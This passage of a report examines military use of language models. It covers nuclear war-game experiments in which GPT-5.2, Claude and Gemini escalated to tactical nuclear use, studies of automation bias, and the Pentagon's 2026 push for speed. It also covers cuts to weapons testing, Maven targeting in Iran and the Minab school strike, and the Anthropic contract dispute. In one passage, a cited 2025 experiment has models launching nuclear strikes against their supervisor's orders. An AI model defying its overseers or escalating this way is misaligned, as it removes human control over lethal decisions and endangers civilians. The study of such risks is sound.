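Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. One power had better technology, and the other had a larger army and a leader who liked taking risks. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. The scenario set a deadline in 12 games and none in the other nine.

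Every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match that intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender, which Payne valued at −95, to strategic nuclear war at 1,000. Nuclear signalling began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and the threat of a strategic nuclear attack at 850. The models saw the actions described in words, without these values. By design, 5 to 15 percent of nuclear-level actions came out one to three steps higher than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

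The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised a lesser nuclear action to the top of the escalation ladder. Nuclear threats and attacks were also poor deterrents. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear-level moves. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one.

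GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and the median of its highest move in each game was 175, a level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and the median was 900. In one game, it showed restraint for most of 18 turns, while Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's actions did not match its threats. On turn 19, one turn before the deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned the campaign into full nuclear war. A buyer who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would, if anything, have thought it too timid.

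The rules explain some of this. Each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had taken the more escalatory action, and a side that gained enough territory won. A game could end in victory, surrender, mutual destruction or at the turn limit, but not in a settlement. Giving up a little to end a crisis may benefit a real leader, but in Payne's game it mostly lost territory. The rules put restrained players at a disadvantage but did not force them to escalate, since GPT-5.2 held back under the same rules and lost. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain some of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

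Twenty-one games are too few to establish that a model will never do something. Payne describes strategic nuclear war as a bright red line for Claude, which did not cross it in 14 appearances (counting both sides of the game it played against itself). If Claude had a 19 percent chance of crossing that line in each appearance, it would still go 14 appearances without crossing it about one time in 20.

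### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the company Scale AI, put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four Chinese models. They used separate prompts instead of a back-and-forth game so that they could collect far more answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state on which of five courses to take: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the state and the wording, shuffled the options and put every prompt to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

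The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended only threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers, and Claude never did.

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation arose because the researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in a model's choice of words. An agency could turn that setting down and would probably get steadier answers, but this would not make them better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often.

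The rate of nuclear options depended a good deal on the state being advised, averaging 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But if an Army staff had a model play the enemy in an exercise, naming North Korea in the prompt would make that enemy much more likely to favor nuclear options, whether or not the real government would act that way. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

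Multiple choice can also make a model look less cooperative than it is. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate in about 70 percent of answers on arms control. When the researchers reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. The experiment also has no human comparison, so it cannot show whether an expert would have been more consistent or more restrained.

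### Whether newer models behave differently

These three experiments used measures too different to show a trend from models that rarely used nuclear weapons in 2023 to models that used them in nearly every game by 2026.

| Experiment | What counted as escalation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Points for every action, from −2 to 60 | None by GPT-4 or Claude 2.0; about 0.2% or less of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2; about 7% by GPT-4-Base |
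| Payne | Position on a ladder of 30 actions | 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | A nuclear threat or nuclear use, out of five options | Under 2% of answers |

GPT-5.2 took part in both of the last two experiments. It almost never recommended nuclear use when it answered single questions, yet it used at least tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. The greater number of opportunities in a game explains only part of this difference, since these games lasted 11 turns on average and a 2 percent chance per turn would add up to about 20 percent. Most of the difference must come from the set-up, which included an opponent that hits back, a history of earlier moves, an approaching deadline and rules that reward the more aggressive side.

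Newer models are not obviously safer in this respect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, describes a 2025 experiment on 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Disobedience is easier to judge than escalation, because an adviser that ignores an order is unfit for military use even if experts disagree about whether a nuclear threat was wise in an imaginary crisis.

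### How people use a machine's advice

In most of the uses the Pentagon has in mind, a model advises a person who makes the decision, so a bad recommendation does harm only if somebody accepts it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily people accept bad recommendations. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had to tell from the shape of an aircraft whether it belonged to their own country's forces or the enemy's. They did five practice rounds, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these ten rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The study randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was fully trained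 or still in training, and whether it was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, their reliance on it rose and then fell as their background in AI (their combined knowledge, familiarity and experience) increased. Horowitz and Kahn estimated the chance that a participant would change an answer at 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. They explain this pattern by arguing that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate their knowledge, and people who know a lot have learned when to check. The estimate for people with the most background is less certain than the others because few participants had that much. Only 25 correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

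Warning people that an adviser was still in training reduced their reliance on an AI less than their reliance on a human. People followed a fully trained human most often, but they followed an AI in training more often than a human in training. A notice on Lantern's screen that testing is incomplete may therefore reduce officers' reliance on Lantern less than intended.

These figures do not measure automation bias, because changing an answer is right when the adviser is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for the bias directly by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the adviser, this public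 group followed the AI's wrong advice 9 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public group. They changed about 9 percent of their answers when the adviser was fully trained and 5 percent when it was still in training, while the public group barely distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was human made hardly any difference to the cadets. They were more likely than the public group to see benefits in AI, but more of them doubted than believed that it was more accurate than people.

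It is less clear that the cadets' education produced this result. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public group got 52 percent, which is close to chance. People who are usually right have less reason to change their answers, whoever the adviser is, and respondents in the nine-country survey who did better in practice also changed their answers less. The cadets were volunteers from one American academy, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. Experienced officers might also do better or worse than these students.

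The experiments probably also make people look more careful than they would be in real service, because the adviser was wrong about as often as it was right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If Lantern were right about 98 bridges in 100, each correct answer would give the lieutenant more reason to stop checking. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system in much the same way.

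Too little trust in automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Targeting and planning

Armed forces would use language models mostly for work more routine than nuclear crises, and the Pentagon has run its own tests on such work. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was trying out five language models on planning in a simulated conflict. Rivera and colleagues quote an Air Force colonel on the team, Matthew Strohmeyer, as saying that the military could deploy the technology "in the very near term". His remark shows that the testers were keen, but not how often the models made mistakes.

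The best-known figures on targeting come from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System to find and pass on targets. The system grew out of Project Maven. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that holds up in war, the Army could do the same work with far fewer people. But the comparison covers only speed and staffing, and a commander would also need to know how often each group chose the wrong target.

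A model can choose an unlawful target without escalating a war, so an escalation score would not reveal that choice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) therefore adapts the simulation by Rivera and colleagues to measure legal risk, moral harm and differences in how models treat regions. It also uses more realistic conflicts and a list of actions closer to modern warfare.

### Games, prompts and command

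Sceptics have reason to doubt that any of this carries over to war. Nobody dies in a war game, and players who know this may take risks they would avoid in office. Payne thinks fear may have helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and a language model presumably has none. But a game and a real crisis differ less for a model than for a person, because the model receives both as text. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, though a model may still have treated the scenario as a game because the nations were named after colours. The lack of stakes is a bigger problem for the experiments on people. The West Point cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey, and nobody was hurt when they misidentified an aircraft.

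Prompts clearly affect the results. Besides the effects of deadlines and named states, Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewording a crisis, or simply running it again, changed a model's decisions. They also cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. It is therefore unwise to call any model a hawk or a dove, but the results still matter to a buyer because officers write prompts too. A major who types that the brigade has an hour left before it is overrun is doing roughly what Payne's deadline scenarios did. The rules of a game are a stronger reason to doubt the results than its wording, since no real crisis automatically awards territory to the more aggressive side.

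Payne himself says that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of such decisions. But Rivera and colleagues argue that an AI meant only to advise can end up making the decisions if people stop thinking about its advice. The aircraft experiments suggest that this could happen but is not certain to, since most participants kept their own answer most of the time.

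Time pressure is a weak point in both lines of research. GPT-5.2 escalated further when a deadline approached, and participants in the nine-country survey followed advice more often in the harder rounds. If both effects carry over to a headquarters, the model would give its most aggressive advice when its users were least inclined to question it. None of these experiments tested this by putting a staff and a language model together in the same crisis. Jensen and colleagues list research on people working with models as a next step.

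### What a buyer could test

An Army buyer could use several of these methods in a trial of Lantern. Officials could ask it the same question dozens of times, vary the deadline, the order of the options and the country, and check whether the recommendation changes. They would need to test each task separately, because good behaviour on one subject is poor evidence of good behaviour on another. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than most. Officials could also insert wrong advice into a staff exercise and count how often officers notice. Both kinds of test are cheap enough to repeat whenever the supplier updates the model.

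Tests like these are better at ruling a system out than at approving it. If Lantern gives no dangerous answers in 300 independent trials, the buyer can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate of dangerous answers is below 1 percent, but only in situations like those tested. But one dangerous answer to a simple question may be enough to reject it.

The rest requires trials with real units. A brigade's copy of Lantern will have the brigade's own documents, software tools and bad radio link, and Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up this way may behave differently from the one they tested. An enemy will also try to feed it false reports. Users change over time too, and the median cadet finished the West Point survey in 12 minutes, which is too short to show whether a lieutenant still opens the source report after Lantern has been right every time for six months.

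Field trials cannot reproduce a nuclear crisis, so a buyer of AI for use in one would have little evidence beyond simulations. After studying 380,000 answers, Jensen and colleagues still do not support using language models to make nuclear decisions.

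## The Pentagon puts speed first, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 the Pentagon held that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems". On this view, commanders lose nothing by insisting on safety, because a system that fails or misleads its users is little help in a war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dropped that position in a memorandum issued on 9 January 2026 and told the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

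Hegseth did not define alignment. The sentence comes in a passage about adoption rates, so he may have been thinking partly of agreement among the Pentagon's own offices. If he meant that systems may not behave as their makers intend, he had decided the result of the earlier break-even calculation for every system before anyone had estimated how often a particular system fails or how much harm it does.

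### The memorandum's instructions

Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The main instructions were these.

| Instruction | Who carries it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Name at least three further AI projects to speed up | Each military department, combatant command and defence agency | 30 days (8 February 2026) |
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | Chief Digital and AI Office | 90 days (9 April) |
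| Put "any lawful use" language in AI contracts | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | 180 days (8 July) |
| Demonstrate seven lead projects to their future users | One leader per project | Six months (9 July) |
| Deploy the latest models | Chief Digital and AI Office | Within 30 days of each public release |
| Waive requirements that slow AI down | A "Barrier Removal Board" | Monthly |
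| Measure how fast projects deploy and operate | Chief Digital and AI Office | Monthly |

Three of the lead projects are about fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways to use AI in combat, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, for tasks from planning a campaign to striking a target. Two more projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is meant to replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure". The memorandum does not explain how to measure whether the pressure deters. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents bring AI to ordinary staff work.

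Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside slow contracting and security approvals. The board can waive only requirements that do not come from statute, so it cannot waive the tests that Congress requires for major weapons. But Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 ethical principles are department policy, and the memorandum does not exempt them from the board's waivers. It also does not specify how the board's power fits with the deputy secretary's power to grant waivers under the directive.

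The measures of success also favour speed. Hegseth said that officials would decide future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission, and he did not ask for a count of errors. A project leader whose budget depends on those figures has a reason to get people logged on but little reason to look for faults. Commanders are also under pressure to use AI, because exercises that do not make meaningful use of it could lose funding under the memorandum.

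The 30-day rule leaves the least time for checking. If Lantern's maker releases a new version in May, the Army is supposed to have it in use by June. Testers could ask it thousands of questions before then, but they could not see how it judges bridges in the autumn floods. Hegseth made quick delivery a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that asked for a longer trial might lose the contract to one that did not.

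The department's main reason for hurrying is China. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering, in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. Michael put the American lead in AI at six to twelve months at a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He accused China of copying American models through distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and of removing their safeguards.

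If the lead is that short, a model that spends nine months in testing may be no better than its Chinese rival by the time soldiers get it. Testers often overlook this drawback. But a lead in working military systems depends on data, training and trust as well as models, and soldiers who have seen a system fail may stop using it.

### Which deadlines the Pentagon met

The lead projects report to senior officials each month, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the results, so outsiders can check only some of the deadlines. GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models, met the six-month deadline because it had been running since December 2025.

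The Pentagon has had less success with the 30-day rule. It announced on 9 February that it would add ChatGPT to the platform, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. In June, OpenAI planned to have it there in July (Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*). Staff got it on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that it had gone through months of security testing. Adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model already on the platform, so later versions may arrive within 30 days. But the delay suggests that the Pentagon will have to relax either the rule or the security checks for new suppliers.

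*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, went live on the same day, although MeriTalk had written in February that it was already on the portal. Officials had also promised Claude, but it was not added because Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms on lawful use.

That refusal shows that officials were demanding "any lawful use" terms by February, well before the July deadline, but not that every new AI contract had them by July. The Pentagon sent out its template clauses on truthful and neutral models in October, six months after its objectivity benchmarks were due. The clauses are separate from the benchmarks, which the department may have set earlier.

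The Pentagon is also trying to speed up security approvals. Edwards reports a pilot in which AI agents do part of the paperwork for an authority to operate. Much of that paperwork is repetitive, so this could save weeks without reducing safety, as long as an official still checks the agents' work.

### GenAI.mil and the frontier contracts

In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic worth up to $200 million each. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* puts the total at up to $800 million for "bespoke" AI systems. The companies may receive much less.

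GenAI.mil opened that December with Google's Gemini, available to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It holds sensitive but unclassified information, and officials want versions for classified work. MeriTalk reported a million unique users after two months, and *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gave 1.5 million in June. According to Edwards, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by early July, and they had built more than 100,000 custom agents.

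ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* still put the total number of users at just over 1.7 million on 31 August, after nine months. Three weeks later, Graham's (2026) *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* reported a weekly figure higher than that total. ChatGPT and Grok probably brought in many new users, though the Pentagon may also have changed how it counts them.

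A unique user may have logged in only once, so the earlier totals are weak evidence of how much staff depend on the platform. Two million in a single week is much better evidence that it has become part of ordinary work. Neither figure measures whether the answers were right. BGR found that staff liked the platform for memos, slides and award recommendations, but some doubted that it was more than an office tool, and others worried about invented facts and leaks of sensitive information. One defence official called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". The department answers that having several suppliers prevents lock-in. That works only if staff can move their documents and agents between models and units don't each build their routines around a single one.

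An unclassified writing tool with a person reading every draft is a sensible place for an army to learn about AI, and an error in a slide deck is usually harmless. Errors matter more in reports to Congress, which legislators use to oversee the Pentagon. Hale found that officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write such reports.

### From $225 million to $55 billion

The 2025 agreements are far smaller than the Pentagon's request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields large numbers of uncrewed vehicles and drones. The group had about $225 million in the 2026 budget. The Pentagon asked for about $55 billion for 2027, over 240 times as much. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* explains that the money covers buying, research, training and maintenance for many programmes across the armed services.

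The military argument rests largely on cost. Iran and others have sent waves of cheap drones, and defenders have shot them down with interceptors that cost far more. A country that keeps doing this will run short of interceptors or money before its enemy runs short of drones. Buying many cheap, AI-steered drones of its own is a reasonable response.

Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the May hearing, worried that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 was not written for. Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. He wanted drones that could hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch.

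He also told Ernst that autonomous weapons carry different levels of risk and that policy should account for the differences. His position is more careful than Hegseth's memorandum, which sets one pace for everything. A mine-hunting drone that mistakes a rock for a mine wastes an hour. A 90-second interception is too fast for a person to direct step by step, but a false alarm might mean firing at a harmless space launch.

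The $55 billion is a request, and Congress will decide whether to fund it. The Pentagon was also counting on $350 billion in defence money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Without that money, Michael said in Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*, "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* supported more spending on drones but argued that lasting progress needs steady yearly funding as well as one-time sums.

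### Cuts to the weapons testing office

While it planned this growth, the Pentagon shrank the office that checks whether new weapons work. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The armed services run most tests of their own weapons. The office guides and oversees this testing, judges the results, and reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress. It covers operational tests, which put a weapon in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests, which show how well it survives an attack or destroys a target.

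The office had begun to work on AI. It issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its directorate for emerging technologies also sponsored the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), which studies how to test systems that keep changing after delivery.

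On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support within seven days. The office lost its directorate for emerging technologies, among other parts. The totals below are sums of the authorized civilian posts that GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists for each area.

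| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Some reports say the office lost half its staff and others say three quarters because they start from different counts. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian posts, perhaps because that figure includes directorates missing from the table. The Washington Times (2025) counted 94 people at work, 82 of them civilians.

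Hegseth thought that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of good weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept more purchases that go wrong so that fewer troops go to war without the equipment they need. But a fault that nobody finds during acquisition becomes an operational risk, because the troops discover it in combat. Former officials made a similar point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

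GAO found that the cuts had reduced what the office could oversee. The remaining assessors each had more programmes, some in fields they did not know, and Military Times reports that they named electronic warfare as a gap. That gap matters for drones, which an enemy will try to jam. The end of contractor support also cut off access to test data for about two months. Assessors have an interest in saying their office needs more staff, so their complaints alone would be weak evidence, but the coverage figures support their account.

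The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for several years. The cuts did not cause the whole drop, because some programmes left the list after they finished testing, merged or were cancelled. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, uses a different count and notes that operational testing of the Army's new rifle was among the items removed.

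Oversight is thinnest for the fastest programmes. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition skips many of the usual steps to field equipment quickly. In February 2026 only 15 of about 110 programmes on this route were on the oversight list, even though Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more of them. Assessors told GAO that the services might use the route to avoid testing. If the Army put Lantern into a targeting system this way, and the programme were as likely as any other on the route to be on the list, the chance that the office was overseeing it would be about 14 percent.

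The office can still impede a bad weapon, and GAO found no faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. This is only mildly reassuring, because the whole audit took place within thirteen months of Hegseth's order, and with fewer people looking, some faults will go unrecorded.

The Pentagon also removed the office's annual reports from its website in 2026. POGO points out that the law requires an unclassified yearly report and requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. It doubts that a wish to "strengthen U.S. operational security posture" can override those requirements. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for the reports back and for the studies behind the cuts. They noted that Congress had told Hegseth to request enough money for the office to do its duties. The 2027 request would instead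 cut the office's budget by two thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft.

Hegseth was right that Pentagon testing needed reform. GAO had found in December 2025 that the policies for most weapons spending largely failed to bring testers in early, when faults are cheap to fix. Early testing could make programmes faster and safer, but it needs more testers at the start. Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the Pentagon had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations.

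### Maven in operations

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the AI tool commanders have relied on most in combat. It combines satellite images, other sensor data, and intelligence about friendly and enemy forces. When it detects a possible target, it can identify available weapons and present a commander with options, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Claude, built into Maven, let people query the system in ordinary language.

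Maven's use grew quickly, from more than 20,000 people in mid-2025 (Republic World, *Maven Smart System Explained*) to over 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A single system is easier to learn and share, but a fault in Maven now reaches far more of the military, and units have fewer older tools to fall back on.

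The best-known evidence of Maven's value is still the Army's comparison of 20 people using it with a staff of 2,000. Republic World also reports that the time to deliver targeting information fell from 12 hours to under a minute. Even if these figures are generous, the savings are very large, but the figures do not measure how often Maven is right.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the first month, an average of more than 400 a day, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in March that his staff were using "a variety of advanced AI tools".

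Most details of how the military used Maven and Claude come from anonymous sources. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), two of them told The Washington Post that the systems had proposed hundreds of targets before the attack, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Outsiders therefore cannot say how many of the 13,000 targets Maven suggested, how many suggestions officers rejected, or how many strikes hit the wrong place.

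### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 120 children. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Pentagon said in March that it was investigating, but it had not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reported.

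Public information about the causes comes mainly from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relay its account. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By about 2017, walls separated the school from the rest of the compound, and a year later satellite images showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

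The officials gave several reasons why nobody caught the mistake in 2026. The order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to check targets, and the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Some officers at Central Command also relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

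Both accounts can be true, because Maven may have done what its contract required while officers believed that it did more. If Bloomberg's sources are right, officers at Minab assumed that the computer would catch their mistakes, whereas the Patriot's testers in 2003 had assumed that crews would catch the computer's. Either assumption leaves nobody checking for some mistakes, and tests of the software alone would not reveal the problem.

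It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. The wrong database entry was years old, and a staff working without AI could have used it too. Maven may have contributed speed, which can lead to more mistaken strikes even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose that one target record in 2,000 describes a site that has since become a school or a clinic. A staff that strikes 20 targets a day would hit such a site about once every hundred days, while one that strikes 13,000 in a month would hit six or seven in that month unless it checked more carefully.

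Better software could do some of that checking. According to Bloomberg's source, Palantir built tools after the strike to review the intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that people had missed. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. Such a requirement would be easy to write into a contract. Hegseth could have included it in his memorandum, which already set requirements for suppliers' models, but the memorandum does not mention civilian harm.

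### What speed achieved in Iran

The war also provides evidence about whether fast targeting wins wars. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was still effectively closed to most tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials thought that the AI systems had largely worked as designed, but that the people using them might not be able to keep up.

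A supporter of the memorandum could fairly answer that targeting systems do not set a war's aims, and that a slower campaign might have cost more American lives. One war is too little evidence to judge how AI affects deterrence. Iran's leaders fought on under heavy bombardment, but China's may look at 1,000 targets in a day and decide not to attack Taiwan. But they may also have noticed the Senate committee's remark that the year's operations exposed how limited American munitions stocks are.

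The department has not softened its view. In September, as some AI companies called for slower development, the Pentagon's top AI officer said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham reported. That was a response to a proposal to stop building better models, whereas Lewis has a different concern, which the Pentagon could address without slowing down much. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because without checking, a force cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

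## The contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

The day before the United States attacked Iran, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, the model that let officers query Maven in ordinary language. Claude's developer, Anthropic, had refused to let the Pentagon use it for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Hegseth then issued two supply chain risk designations, which allow a department to exclude a supplier on national security grounds. A federal judge in California ruled against one of them in August 2026. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, and it was still in force in late November while Anthropic sought a rehearing.

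### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest record of what followed, and the two sides mostly did not dispute the facts Judge Rita Lin set out in it. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July the company signed one of the agreements worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

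Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human intentions, runs software that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and holds customers to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the software cannot interrupt harmful activity and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that ban and could not read the Pentagon's prompts, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep to its contract.

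### Two uses and one clause

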